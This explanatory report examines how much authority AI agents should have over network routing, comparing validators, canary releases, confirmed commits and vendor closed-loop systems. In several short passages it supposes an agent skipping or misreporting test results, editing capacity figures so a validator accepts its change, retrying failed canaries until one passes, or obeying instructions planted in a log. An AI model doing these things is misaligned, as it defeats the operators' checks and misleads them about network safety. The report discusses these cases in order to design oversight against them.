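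Zhang and colleagues describe how Confucius turns an operator's request into a chart that reuses Meta's existing procedures and tools, so the agents do not have to invent their own. Confucius verifies and validates the workflow before any operation that might change the network. The agent can carry out approved workflows, but it does not have the authority to commit a change. Wang and colleagues add that Confucius relies on the validation methods Meta already used for critical operations, and that it also has its own validation framework to guard against regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work. Confucius's two years of use and 60 applications are good evidence that such a system is practical in a very large network, but they do not show how many bad changes the checks stopped.

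*Aether* (2026) presents a design modeled on how programmers work on shared code. Each proposed change gets its own snapshot of the network, and verification tools check that snapshot before anyone merges the change into the main version. If two changes conflict, only the affected layers need new tests. This handles the case where a colleague changes the traffic split after an engineer approves a proposal but before it is deployed.

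In *Aether*, AI agents start the verification tools through the same protocol that GÉANT's agents used for their lookups. Agents that can test their drafts will probably write better ones. But to protect the network, the deployment pipeline must also run the tests, whether or not the agent did, and read the results directly. Otherwise an agent could skip a test or misreport its outcome, and safety would again depend on the model.

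### When the validator has the same wrong data

The main objection to this view is that a validator can make the same mistake as the AI. For example, East may now handle only 3,000 requests a second while the operator's database still lists 8,000. The agent may then propose a 45/55 split that sends East 4,500, and a validator that reads the same database will accept it. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of tools like Batfish, which check the consequences of their inputs but assume the inputs are correct. Wrong inputs were the most common cause of major outages in the large cloud network studied in the paper.

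A program called CrossCheck tests the inputs to the central controller that chooses paths in a wide-area network connecting data centres. The controller uses a table of how much traffic needs to go from each edge router to every other one, and a map of the links and their capacity. CrossCheck compares both with readings from the routers, mainly the counters that record how many bytes each link has sent and received.

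It can do this because traffic does not appear from nowhere or vanish, a principle called flow conservation. For a link *l* from router X to router Y,

$$l_{out}^{X} = l_{in}^{Y}, \qquad \sum_{l} l_{in}^{X} = \sum_{l} l_{out}^{X}, \qquad l_{demand} = l_{out}^{X} = l_{in}^{Y}$$

Router Y receives the traffic that router X sends over the link between them. All traffic that enters a router also leaves it. If the demand table is right, the traffic that should use the link adds up to the amount the counters show.

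Real networks satisfy these equations only roughly, because packets are in transit, some get lost, and routers take readings at different times. In a production network, Krentsel and colleagues found that the counters at the two ends of a link differed by less than 4% on 95% of links. The load calculated from demand was less accurate, mostly because paths changed during the measurements. It came within 5.6% of the counters on three quarters of links.

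Counters can also be wrong, so CrossCheck corrects their readings before it checks anything. It collects five estimates of the load on each link: the counter reading at each end, the load calculated from demand, and the load that would balance incoming and outgoing traffic at each of the two routers. In one example, router X receives 100, 40 and 60 units on its incoming links and sends 50 and 70 on two outgoing links, so its remaining outgoing link must be carrying 80. If a bug makes both counters on that link read zero, CrossCheck goes with the other three estimates, which are all near 80.

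The neighbouring counters may be faulty too, so CrossCheck repeats the balance calculation 20 times for each router, randomly picking one of the available readings for each neighbouring link, and gives more weight to results that recur. It fixes the value for the link it is most confident about, then repeats the process for the remaining links. Krentsel and colleagues prove that this always repairs a single link with bad counters if the demand table, the paths and the other counters are right.

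CrossCheck then compares the repaired loads with the loads that the demand table implies. A faulty router produces mismatches on its own links, while a wrong demand table produces them all over the network, because each entry affects every link along its path. On the test network, CrossCheck counted a link as matching if the two loads differed by no more than about 5.6%, and flagged the demand table if no more than 71.4% of links matched. Both thresholds came from two weeks of calibration on that network. CrossCheck checks the map by taking a majority vote on whether each link is up, using four status readings and the repaired load.

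CrossCheck ran for four weeks beside the live controller in shadow mode, meaning that nobody acted on its verdicts, and it raised no false alarms. This matters because the check runs constantly. If a controller made a decision every five minutes, a false-alarm rate of 1% would give about 80 false alarms in four weeks, and operators would soon ignore them.

CrossCheck also caught the one real fault the researchers know of in that period. A software release had made a database count all demand twice, and the existing checks, which look mainly for impossible values, missed it. The error lasted for most of three days before someone noticed it. It was in a copy of the database that the live controller did not use, so it caused no outage. One fault is too few to estimate how often CrossCheck would miss one.

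In simulations, Krentsel and colleagues deleted traffic at random from the demand table. CrossCheck detected 74% of the errors that removed 2% to 3% of total traffic and all of those that removed 5% or more. When they raised some entries and lowered others, so that the total hardly changed, CrossCheck did slightly worse on the cloud network and clearly worse on a research network with 12 routers.

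CrossCheck raised no false alarms with up to 30% of the counters reading zero. It was more sensitive to missing path data, raising false alarms once more than 4% of routers failed to report their forwarding tables. The repair step accounts for much of this resilience. In tests on data from GÉANT's network with 30% of the counters faulty, more than 90% of correct inputs set off an alarm without the repair, compared with under 2% with the full repair.

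Larger networks make the verdict more reliable. If *p* is the chance that a link matches when the inputs are correct, and Γ the share of links that must match, the chance of a false alarm on *n* links is at most

$$e^{-n\,D(\Gamma \,\|\, p)}, \qquad D(\Gamma \,\|\, p) = \Gamma \ln\frac{\Gamma}{p} + (1-\Gamma)\ln\frac{1-\Gamma}{1-p}$$

With *p* at about 0.75 and Γ at 0.714, *D* is about 0.0034. The formula then caps the false-alarm rate at about 3.5% for 1,000 links and about 0.004% for 3,000 links. The cap is 68% for the 116 links in the GÉANT data, which guarantees very little. The proof also assumes that links are independent, and a fault that affects a whole router breaks that assumption.

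### Simple and decoupled

The reply to the objection is that a validator should collect its data separately from the software it checks and be simple enough to have few bugs of its own. CrossCheck stores raw counters in its own database and skips the processing that the controller's inputs go through, where many errors arise. Its repair and validation code is about 350 lines of Python. A run takes about 10 seconds on a large network and can happen while the controller is still computing its next action.

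The separation is deliberately incomplete. The demand table that CrossCheck tests also gets one of the five votes on each link, because in simulations the repair step produced many more false alarms without it. The researchers also had to adjust CrossCheck for a real network, where some routers count packet headers and others do not. This made every load calculated from demand about 2% too low until they corrected for it. An operator who wants an independent validator has to understand the measurements well enough to make such corrections.

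The same idea would work for the two regions. The load balancers can count the requests they send to East and the answers that come back. If 6,000 requests go in each second and 3,000 answers come out, East cannot handle 8,000, whatever capacity the database lists. A validator with access to those two counts would reject the 45/55 split.

Counters measure what a region is doing now, but spare capacity is harder to measure. West answers all 4,000 of its requests, but that does not prove it could answer 6,000. Counters also cannot show that a colleague plans to take some of West's machines offline that evening.

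The CrossCheck tests used a conventional controller, not a language model, and CrossCheck only warned operators without blocking anything. Bilal and colleagues caution that a traditional verifier can justify putting a gate in front of an AI agent without showing that any agent has worked successfully behind one. In their survey of the field, the evidence is fairly strong for agents that read and diagnose, but much thinner for agents that change configurations. For now, the case for validators rests on good tests of the validators and on Meta's experience.

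### Failures that no rule anticipates

Ma, Ceccarelli and colleagues, engineers at Huawei, Cisco and Telefónica, raise a different objection in *Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents*, another Internet-Draft, from July 2026. They argue that fixed checks, including allow lists and block lists, assume that somebody can predict every way an agent might fail, while language models can behave in ways nobody predicted.

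The objection is stronger against block lists than against allow lists, because a block list requires the operator to imagine the bad actions. With an allow list, the operator only has to name the good ones, and the code rejects everything else, including actions nobody imagined. Permitted actions can still cause harm in combination, such as the four 10-point moves that add up to 20/80, or 1,000 agents that each restart a port in the same minute. To catch these combinations, a validator has to check the state of the whole network as well as the proposal.

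Ma and colleagues would add a supervision layer that can act while an agent is running. It could cut the agent's permissions from read-write to read-only when the network is in trouble, and pause or stop the agent even if the model has stopped responding. Agents would also have to check that their data is fresh and intact. This is weaker protection than CrossCheck's because the agent does the checking itself. The supervisor could be a person, an automated system or another agent. If it is another agent that uses a language model, it may make the same mistakes as the first, and safety again depends on a model being right.

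Validators can also fail because someone changes their settings. If the agent can write to the database that holds West's capacity, it can get the 20/80 split accepted by changing the figure from 6,000 to 9,000. It might do this without ill intent if it is trying to fix a slow service, keeps running into a rejection, and concludes that the capacity figure is out of date. Smith and Palin forbid agents to modify their own rules, limits and lists of actions. In the two-region example, that ban would have to cover the capacity figures and every script and pipeline that can write to them.

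## The view that AI may act alone on a small share of traffic

Reviewers and validators both work from a description of the network, such as a configuration file or a capacity figure, and some faults don't appear in any description. Suppose the agent proposes moving part of East's traffic onto a link from a new carrier, whose equipment silently drops packets above a certain size. Batfish would find a path, the capacity check would show enough room, and an engineer would probably approve the change. Small pages would load, but photo uploads would hang. If the operator sent 5% of the traffic over the link for a few minutes, failed uploads would reveal the fault without affecting the other 95% of requests.

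Supporters of canary-only autonomy would let an AI agent try a change on a small share of traffic without asking anyone, as long as something else decides whether the change goes further. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run large services, argues for canaries on the grounds that test environments differ from the live system and tests never cover every case, so some defects appear only under real traffic. It also shows that a change that breaks 20% of the requests it touches will break 20% of all requests if it goes out everywhere, but only 1% if it touches 5% of traffic. This limit on the damage holds whether the agent misread a dashboard, invented a value or followed instructions that an attacker planted in a log, provided the agent has no other way to change the network.

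Operators already rely on canaries for ordinary software. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate from the navigation app Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of the incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. Dauginis and Chen write in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that over 80% of releases at CloudKitchens go through a canary, and they expect companies to need canaries more as AI writes more code. Meta's *Trust but canary* (2026) makes a similar case for configuration changes. These companies are describing their own practice, though, and none of them measured an agent that starts canaries on live routes.

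### Who starts the canary and who widens it

Google separated the power to evaluate a change from the power to make it years before language models could propose a route. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a central program, CAS, that evaluated hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. A rollout tool applies a change to part of a service and gives CAS a list of the machines with and without it. CAS compares the two groups and returns a pass or a fail, and the rollout tool then widens the change, reverses it or alerts a person. CAS never changes anything in production. It deliberately gives no confidence score, because the rollout tool would then need a rule for how much confidence is enough.

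In this arrangement, an AI agent submits requests to the rollout tool. In the East/West example, the agent might request a 5-point shift, from 60/40 to 55/45, as the first step towards 20/80. The tool holds the password for the mesh or the DNS service, rejects any canary above its limit, applies the change and starts a timer. A separate judge evaluates the measurements. The agent can see the results and withdraw its request, but it cannot lengthen the timer, edit the thresholds or order the next step.

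CAS has a third possible result, "none", for when its own infrastructure is down and it cannot evaluate the canary. If an agent started the canary, the safe response to "none" is to reverse the change. Otherwise a monitoring failure would leave a route in service that had not been evaluated.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) deals with agents that modify themselves, but its rules also apply well to network routing. It requires a proposed modification to be frozen, pass an audit, run as a canary with bounded traffic and permissions, and meet criteria the operator wrote in advance before it becomes permanent. Each canary needs an explicit stop condition and a named authority that can stop it. The candidate must not change while the canary runs, since the monitored version would then differ from the audited one. A routing agent that adjusts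 its route halfway through the test would have to start again with a new candidate.

Some designs give the AI more control. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) describes a team moving a web application to a pipeline in which an AI agent assesses error rates, delays and resource use during each canary and handles the rollback. This saves people work, but if the same agent also chose the change, one misunderstanding can lead it both to choose a bad route and to approve it. Letting AI act alone on canary traffic therefore depends on keeping the choice of a change separate from the assessment of it.

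Supporters disagree about whether a program or a person should promote a successful canary to all traffic. If a program promotes every canary that passes, the agent's change can reach all traffic without a person seeing it, and the operator has to trust the pass criteria completely. If a person promotes it, the change has to wait, but that person can judge it by measurements from real traffic instead of a forecast. Bilal and colleagues suggest giving this reviewer a fixed bundle containing the change, its preconditions, the completed checks, the canary plan, the rollback triggers and pointers to the evidence. The canary also needs an expiry time, because one that nobody promotes or cancels can stay at 5% of traffic for weeks and effectively become permanent.

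### How to make a canary in each part of the network

Limiting the share of traffic is easiest with a service mesh. The operator gives the new route a weight of 5 and the old one 95, and can undo this with one more edit. But the proxies divide individual requests, so one customer's first click may take the new route and the next click the old one. Google warns that a canary's response can change what the customer's browser sends next, and so alter the behaviour of the group meant to stay untouched. Dividing traffic by customer, for instance with a browser cookie, avoids most of this.

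At a load balancer, the unit is usually a pool of machines. If the service has twenty equal pools, an agent could change the health-check settings on one and affect 5% of the traffic. A bad health check may drop good machines from the pool, and the balancer may then send their requests elsewhere. Customers would notice nothing, so the judge has to watch the number of machines left in the pool as well as the number of failed requests.

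DNS weights of 1 and 19 also give 5% in theory, but resolvers cache answers, so the operator should measure the real share at the servers. Cached answers also delay the rollback, so the operator should shorten the time to live before the canary starts. If it was a day, the operator has to shorten it a full day ahead, since resolvers may keep the old answer for that long.

For an SD-WAN, the natural canary is one site. The controller gives a single branch the new delay threshold or preferred link and leaves the others alone. But a branch is a poor sample because it has its own internet provider, its own working hours and perhaps a dozen people on the phone. It is better to compare the branch with a similar one that keeps the old policy than with itself before the change. Google calls before-and-after comparisons risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any measurement.

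BGP offers the least control over how much traffic a change affects. An operator can apply a new routing policy to one router, or announce an address block from one location only, but cannot choose which 5% of the internet will respond. A change to one router can disturb other networks, as in Cloudflare's Miami leak. A safer trial uses a block of addresses that serves no customers. It shows whether other networks accept the announcement and which route their traffic takes in, but not how real traffic would behave.

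### Changes that have no small version

Some changes can't be limited to a small share of traffic. If an operator withdraws an address block from every location, no part of the internet keeps the old route for comparison. Every resolver reads the same list of a domain's name servers from the zone above it. In a network that runs OSPF, each router calculates its paths from a shared map, so changing the cost of one link can move traffic on routers the agent never touched. Replacing the controller's own configuration can't be limited to a small share of traffic either.

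Other changes can be applied to only some routers, but doing so is dangerous. If only one of two routers has a new policy, they may pass traffic back and forth in a loop. An ordinary update leaves the routers mismatched for seconds, but a canary on one router deliberately keeps them that way for minutes or hours.

A canary also misses some faults, such as a route that bypasses a firewall, which only a test of the path itself would catch. And reversing a change does not undo what happened while it was live. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* makes this point about agents' actions in the outside world. For a route, the equivalent would be a failed payment, or private data that crossed a network it should not have. A careful operator would send all these changes to a person or a validator instead of letting the agent make them.

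### How many requests a canary needs

A canary can pass by luck. If a bad path fails a fraction *p* of requests, and the failures are independent, the chance that *n* requests show no failure at all is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a path fails 1% of requests, there is a 30% chance that none of 120 canary requests will fail. The canary needs about 299 requests for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

One failure proves little, though, because good paths sometimes fail too. Suppose the normal failure rate is 0.1% and the controller reverses the change at the first failure.

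| Requests in the canary | Chance that a path failing 1% shows no failure | Chance that a normal path (0.1%) sets off a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30% | 11% |
| 299 | 5% | 26% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 63% |

With more requests, this rule catches bad paths more often but also rejects good ones more often. A rule that counts failures works better. If the controller waits for 1,000 requests and reverses the change when five or more fail, it misses the bad path about 3% of the time and wrongly rejects the normal one about 0.4% of the time.

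In the invented service, a 5% canary receives 500 requests a second, so 1,000 requests take two seconds. Davidovič and Beyer nevertheless report that CAS needs at least five minutes of data in practice. Some faults take time to develop, such as a queue that slowly fills, and a few seconds of traffic may all come from a handful of customers, which breaks the assumption of independence. A branch office that makes 30 phone calls a day would need ten days to make 299 calls. The router could send 299 probes in five minutes, at one a second, but a probe tests only the link, not whether a call sounded right.

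Detecting small differences requires much larger samples. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* treats the first stage as a check for severe failures, such as a fivefold rise in crashes or an extra 200 milliseconds of delay, and leaves subtler comparisons to later stages with more users.

An agent may keep retrying a failed change until it passes, which patient engineers mostly avoid doing. A path that fails 1% of requests passes a 120-request canary 30% of the time, so an agent that submits it five times has an 83% chance of at least one pass. Retrying could also weaken CAS, which learned what was normal from past results. Davidovič and Beyer warn that if users kept retrying a dangerous change, CAS would eventually stop flagging it. The rollout tool should therefore record failed canaries and block the same change, or a trivially edited copy, until a person has looked at it.

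The choice of measurements matters as much as the length of the test. Google recommends choosing a few measurements that track what customers experience, perhaps no more than a dozen, and reporting them separately for the canary. In the guide's example, the 20% failure rate on 5% of traffic shows up as 1% overall, which may look like an ordinary bad day. The time window for each measurement also has to fit the length of the canary, because an errors-per-hour figure can cause a 30-minute canary to be rejected for failures that happened before it began.

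### A healthy canary can hide an overload

The agent in the East/West example wants to change the traffic split from 60/40 to 20/80. Its canary moves 5 points, which raises West's load from 4,000 requests a second to 4,500. West can handle 6,000, so nothing slows down, no request fails and the canary passes, however long it runs and however good the statistics are. The full change would send West 8,000 requests a second and overload it, but the canary can't show this because it never brings West's total load near capacity. This is the main weakness of canary-only autonomy for routing, because a large part of what routing changes do is move load from one place to another.

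Promotion in steps brings the problem into view before the change is complete:

| Split (East/West) | West's load (requests a second) | Share of West's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 4,500 | 75% |
| 50/50 | 5,000 | 83% |
| 45/55 | 5,500 | 92% |
| 40/60 | 6,000 | 100% |
| 35/65 | 6,500 | 108% |

West reaches its capacity at 60% of traffic. Real servers usually slow down as they approach capacity, so a judge that measures delay would probably stop the rollout at 55% or 60%. A judge that counts only failures would let it continue to 65%, where West receives 500 requests a second more than it can handle. If those excess requests fail and the controller takes five minutes to react, 150,000 requests fail, compared with 600,000 if the whole change had been made at once. Increasing the share by one point at a time near the limit would reduce the number of failures further.

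Comparing the canary with the control also misleads here. At 65%, the requests moved to West and those already there slow down together, so the comparison shows no difference. Google's guide warns about this kind of sharing and advises also checking against absolute limits, such as a maximum delay the operator has promised customers.

Moving traffic in steps reveals the limit only for the traffic flowing at the time. Google notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load. Suppose the agent works at night, when the service receives 3,000 requests a second. Every step passes, and at the last one West comfortably handles 2,400. The next morning, West overloads as soon as total traffic rises above 7,500. *AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on how Google lets AI agents act on its production systems, likewise states that emptying a site may be a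 low risk under normal conditions and a high one at a regional peak. In Google's design, an agent that wants to empty a site has to send the request to a separate control plane, which first verifies the available capacity. The capacity check is therefore still necessary, and it has to use the day's expected peak instead of the current traffic.

### Why the limit has to be shared

A limit of 5% per canary does not cap the number of canaries. If ten agents each start one, and each picks its 5% of requests independently, the chance that a given request is in none of them is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%. About 40% of requests therefore pass through at least one unapproved experiment, even though every agent has kept to its limit.

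When a request falls into two canaries at once and fails, nobody can tell which change caused the failure. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, partly for this reason and partly because engineers find it hard to keep track of several during an emergency. A shared ledger can enforce either this rule or a 5% cap on the total share of traffic in canaries. The rollout tool reserves each canary's share before it starts, and blocks the canary if the total would exceed the cap. Papapanagiotou and colleagues put global rate limits in the same control plane that checks capacity, and the limits apply equally to agents and people.

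The limit should account for time as well as share of traffic. A service that promises to answer 99.9% of requests can fail completely for the equivalent of about 43 minutes in a 30-day month and still keep that promise. Engineers call this allowance an error budget. A 5% canary that fails every request for ten minutes uses up half a minute of it. An agent that ran such canaries back to back would use up the month's budget in a little over 14 hours without ever exceeding 5% of traffic.

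### Undoing a canary automatically

Cloudflare's release system, Health Mediated Deployment, can continue, pause or reverse a rollout. *Scaling with safety* (Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues) explains that each service supplies its own signals. One example is the share of requests in the past ten minutes that returned a server error, with a threshold of 0.1%. The system divides the company's machines into slices and evaluates those that have the new version. Engineers also test the rules on records of past incidents to measure how quickly the rules would have reacted.

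The length of the averaging window limits that speed. If traffic is steady and no requests failed earlier in the window, a route that starts failing 1% of requests takes a minute to push a ten-minute average failure rate over 0.1%, and a route that fails 0.2% takes five minutes.

All this assumes that the controller can still reach the device it has to repair, and a bad routing change may cut that connection. Routers have long had a safeguard, the "confirmed commit" operation in NETCONF, a standard protocol through which programs change router settings. The engineer Jonathan Hansford pointed out in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013) that the name is confusing, because the commit still needs confirming. The program sends new settings, which the router starts using at once, and the router sets a timer, by default for 600 seconds. If a second, confirming commit arrives in time, the settings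 become permanent. Otherwise, the router restores the old ones by itself. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* recommends the operation for checking that a change does not lock administrators out. Nokia offers it on its routers with the same default.

The timer only tests whether someone is able and willing to confirm the change. It becomes a canary test when a separate controller confirms only once the measurements look good. NETCONF normally requires the confirmation to come from the session that made the change, and the router reverts if that session ends first. To let a separate controller confirm, the program making the change can attach a token that allows any session holding it to do so.

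Several details could defeat the arrangement if the agent has its own account on the router:

- Whoever sets the token knows it, so an agent that sends the first commit could also send the second.
- On Juniper's routers, a program can postpone the deadline indefinitely by repeating the request, and the longest timeout it may ask for is 4,294,967,295 seconds, about 136 years.
- A confirming commit may carry additional changes, which would then become permanent without any trial.
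- Juniper does not support confirmed commits on its ephemeral configuration database, a separate store meant for fast changes by programs, which is where an automation team might well want an agent to work.

The rollout tool should therefore make both commits itself, compare the settings before the second, and keep the starting configuration. A promotion by steps can involve several confirmed commits in a row. Hansford's proposed correction would have the router roll back to the state before the first of them, but the RFC Editor has only held that wording for a future revision.

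Confirmed commit restores only the router itself. BGP announcements and DNS answers that have already spread take longer to clear.

### Cloudflare's Code Orange programme

The largest published attempt to use canaries for fast configuration changes followed two Cloudflare outages in late 2025. Cloudflare's distribution system, Quicksilver, sent settings to 90% of servers within seconds, without the staged rollout that the company used for software. In December 2025 Cloudflare declared a "Code Orange", which puts a project ahead of all other work, and by May 2026 it had announced that the programme was complete (Cloudflare, 2026).

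Its central piece is a system named Snapstone, which packages a configuration change and releases it gradually, with live health monitoring and automatic rollback. The team that owns a service defines what counts as success, how the rollout proceeds and what happens if it fails. Teams could release settings this way before, but each had to build much of the system alone, and few did so consistently. With Snapstone, a team can protect any kind of setting this way, such as a data file or an on/off flag, as soon as someone recognises it as risky.

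Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Workers, its platform for running customers' programs, receives changes in waves, and the least critical groups get updates sooner and more often. In one seven-day period its deployment process started more than 50 times, and the waves often overlapped with those of the previous and next releases. This overlap goes against Google's advice to run one canary at a time, but it is probably unavoidable when a company changes a system seven times a day.

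Cloudflare also changed how its services handle a bad setting that gets through. Where possible, a service that receives data it cannot read now keeps its last good configuration. If it has none, it either continues with reduced functions or stops, as decided in advance for that service. A router or proxy could treat an unreadable routing table the same way.

The programme would hold back a faulty setting whether an AI agent or an engineer wrote it. The change behind the first outage was an automatic update to the software that detects bots. The programme works better for some faults than others. A file that crashes the software reading it will do so on the first 1% of machines, but an overload like West's would pass the early waves. The announcement covers most of Cloudflare's internal changes but not the ones its customers make, so Snapstone may not slow down an agent that edits a customer's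 DNS records on the customer's behalf.

### When a small share is too little

Canary-only autonomy is least useful in an emergency. If East's capacity falls to 3,000 requests a second, the best available split is 40/60, and an agent that could act freely would move there at once. An agent limited to 5-point steps, with five minutes of data before each promotion, would take fifteen minutes to get there, and about 900,000 more requests would fail. If a person had to wake up and promote each step, even more would fail.

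The usual answer is an emergency procedure for bypassing the gates. Cloudflare has "break glass" procedures that let certain staff raise their own permissions during a serious incident. In the 2025 outages, the company's security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed, so it built backup access to 18 key services and rehearsed using it with more than 200 people in April 2026. An operator who adopts canary-only autonomy will need a similar procedure that the agent can't use, because an agent that can declare an emergency can move all of the traffic.

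## The view that AI may make routine changes everywhere

Supporters of the most permissive view would let AI make routine changes anywhere in the network without waiting for an approval or a canary, within limits that people set beforehand, so that people can focus on unusual cases. Engineers call this closed-loop operation. Zhang and colleagues distinguish it from open-loop automation, in which a program runs a fixed procedure without using feedback to correct it.

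The most vocal supporters are companies that sell such software, chiefly Cisco and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE).

### More alerts than people can read

Supporters of this view first point to the number of alerts that network teams receive. According to Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026), the preview of a survey report, the average organisation receives about 4,100 monitoring alerts a day, and roughly half concern the network. One specialist can close about 21 a day, so investigating every network alert would take about 100 people, but a typical team has 5 to 15. Organisations close 46% of alerts without investigating them, and some of those must indicate real faults.

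Supporters also point to speed. Computer Weekly's *How AI is being used to manage networks* describes a Tata Communications service that connects companies' data centres and reroutes traffic within seconds of a disruption, without anyone stepping in. No engineer can respond that quickly, and requests keep failing until one does.

The remaining argument is that people make mistakes too. An engineer may type 450 milliseconds instead of 45, but software that copies the figure from a policy will not. *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role* (Desmond, 2026) quotes the analyst Zeus Kerravala, who expects agents to make mistakes, "but a lot fewer than people will". Kerravala compares them to self-driving cars, which crash less often than cars with human drivers. But a car crash involves a few vehicles, while one wrong route can affect every customer, so an agent could make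 fewer mistakes than engineers and still do more harm.

The alert figures are weaker evidence than they look. Fifteen people closing 21 alerts each would get through 315 a day, about 15% of the network alerts, yet Cisco's figures imply that organisations investigate more than half. One investigation probably often closes many alerts, because a single broken link can set off dozens. If so, 100 specialists is too high an estimate. Reading alerts also requires no power to change anything, so an agent could sort through 2,000 a day with a read-only account, which supporters of human approval would welcome.

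Better evidence for giving agents write access comes from Omdia's survey, in which 57% of the managers said their change processes cannot keep up, according to Infobae. Cisco adds that performance problems take a mean of 88 hours to fix. A few very long incidents pull that figure up, and the median is 12.5 hours. The long incidents are probably the hardest to diagnose, so automating routine repairs may not shorten them much.

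Cisco also argues that AI itself will make networks busier, but its forecasts differ widely. Infobae reports on a Cisco analysis in which AI traffic is on course to double every six months, which would multiply it by 64 in three years. BizTech reports that Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, told a conference in June 2026 that he expected it to triple over three years. The two figures may measure different kinds of traffic.

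### One kind of repair at a time

Vendors give AI control of a network in stages. HPE's AI system, Marvis, has a list of repair types, and customers switch them on one at a time.

One of them fixes missing VLANs. Suppose office laptops use VLAN 40, and someone forgets to add it to the switch port behind a wireless access point. The laptops connect to the Wi-Fi, but their traffic doesn't get through. Marvis finds the mismatch and corrects the configuration by itself. GÉANT's trial automated nearly the same task but still required a person's approval. HPE used to offer a "driver-assisted" version of the repair, and HPE (2026) announced the autonomous version in May 2026. A category of change can therefore start under supervision and become autonomous once the vendor and its customers trust the repair.

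The list of problems Marvis handles has grown quickly. In September 2025 HPE added misconfigured ports, capacity problems and non-compliant hardware, with what Campus Technology's *HPE Announces Agentic AI Enhancements to Mist Platform* (2025) calls full IT oversight. By May 2026 Marvis could also block unauthorised DHCP servers, which assign network addresses without permission. At its Discover conference in Barcelona, HPE (2026) added network loops, conflicting addresses and stuck ports, along with a common framework for choosing an action, carrying it out and checking the result. Customers' policies determine which actions run automatically and which wait for an operator.

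Most of these repairs do not choose a path for traffic. When a VLAN is missing or a port is stuck, the software returns the network to its intended state. The items on HPE's list that come closest to routing are repairs for "routing inconsistencies" in data centres and tuning of control plane policies at offices. For DNS problems, Marvis only guides the IT team. On the main routes between sites, it tests paths for instability and congestion and supplies evidence for a repair, according to Voice&Data's *HPE expands agentic AI and security in self-driving networks*. Even a company that advertises full autonomy therefore leaves people to make many of the decisions about where traffic should go.

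HPE's sales claims go further than its products. In *HPE Networking VP Jeff Aaron* (Burke, 2026), Aaron says that competitors still detect a problem and "flip it over to a human". *HPE Networking President Rami Rahim On Latest Self-Driving Network Innovation* (Burke, 2026), published the same day, describes HPE's new data-centre tools, which find the cause of a problem and recommend next steps.

HPE's Dynamic Capacity Optimization also raises doubts about the idea that people set the limits. It adjusts the channels and power of Wi-Fi radios "beyond predefined operational ranges", based on patterns it has learned. With Wi-Fi, the worst result is probably a bad connection in part of a building. An agent with the same freedom over traffic weights could exceed West's capacity whenever past data suggested it was safe.

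The best evidence that such repairs work comes from the UK Ministry of Justice, a customer that credits HPE's system with contributing to a fall of about 75% in service desk tickets. Such a fall would be unlikely if the system often broke things. But it came during a four-year overhaul in which the ministry also took over the management of about 15,000 devices, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the software. Tickets also count only the problems that users notice and report.

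Cisco is more cautious. When it expanded its agents in February 2026, it argued that operations at human speed could no longer keep up. But Söldner and Brinkmann (2026) report in *Cisco expands AgenticOps with AI for network and security* that the agents were to take measures only after confirmation. Cisco's *From signal to action* states that the goal is not to remove operators from the loop and that trust has to come before more autonomy.

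A Cisco console that entered beta testing in June shows a confidence score and a risk score beside each recommendation. These scores could help an operator decide which proposals to read first, but they are a poor substitute for checking West's capacity, though a customer might be tempted to approve every change with a high enough score. Google deliberately left such scores out of its canary system.

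### The TM Forum's levels of autonomy

Telecom companies describe their progress toward automation on a scale from the TM Forum, their industry association. It runs from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where software does. The examples below apply the scale to the two-region service.

| Level | What software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Nothing beyond displaying data | An engineer notices that East is slow and edits the weights |
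| 1, assisted | Runs repetitive steps that people have set up | The engineer starts a script that applies the new weights |
| 2, partial | Runs closed loops for some equipment under certain conditions | The load balancer drops failed machines, and people choose the split |
| 3, conditional | Senses changes and adjusts one part of the network | The mesh controller moves the split within a fixed range |
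| 4, high | Predicts problems and decides across several parts | An agent changes mesh weights, DNS and branch links together |
| 5, full | Runs every service in every part, for its whole life | Software also plans new capacity, and nobody is on call |

In a survey that the chip company Nvidia published in February 2026, 88% of organisations placed themselves between levels 1 and 3, according to Computer Weekly. That range is too wide to be much use, because a company at level 1 runs scripts while one at level 3 lets software steer some of its traffic. Only about a quarter of the 1,000 responses came from network operators, and the rest came from equipment makers, software suppliers, consultants and others. The survey still suggests that few companies think they have reached level 4.

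HPE has its own five-stage scale for network autonomy. In ITmedia's *「つながる」だけでは不十分 HPEが描くSelf-Driving Networkとセキュリティの融合* (2026), an article sponsored by HPE's Japanese subsidiary, the HPE executive Sujai Hajela describes the scale and puts current technology at stage 4 or above. At stage 4, software recommends a fix, and full autonomy comes at stage 5. On the TM Forum's scale, software already makes the decisions at level 4, so a buyer needs to know which scale a "level 4" claim refers to.

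Zhang and colleagues doubt that any single scale of automation works. They rate a system separately on how it makes decisions, how it adapts, what knowledge it has, how people communicate with it, and how much authority it has. The fixed rule that removes East after a failed health check makes the simplest kind of decision and uses only the result of that check, but it can send all 10,000 requests a second to West without anyone's approval. An agent that compares several remedies and predicts their effects may have no authority at all. Ranking them on a single scale would do little to help an operator judge which is more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the degree of automation an unreliable guide to whether software should be trusted to change a network.

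### What managers say they would allow

The Cisco and Omdia survey, published on 23 September 2026, is the main evidence that companies want closed-loop operation. ITmedia describes the sample as 1,000 decision-makers for IT and network operations in North America, Western Europe and Asia-Pacific, all at organisations with at least 500 employees. Omdia ran it on Cisco's commission, according to Открытые системы's *ИИ-агенты помогают управлять все более сложными сетями* (2026). Desmond and Infobae report these results:

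| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Use agentic tools that take corrective action on the live network | 51% |
| Comfortable with a high or fully autonomous role for AI | 80% |
| – only if a person approves the actions | 56% |
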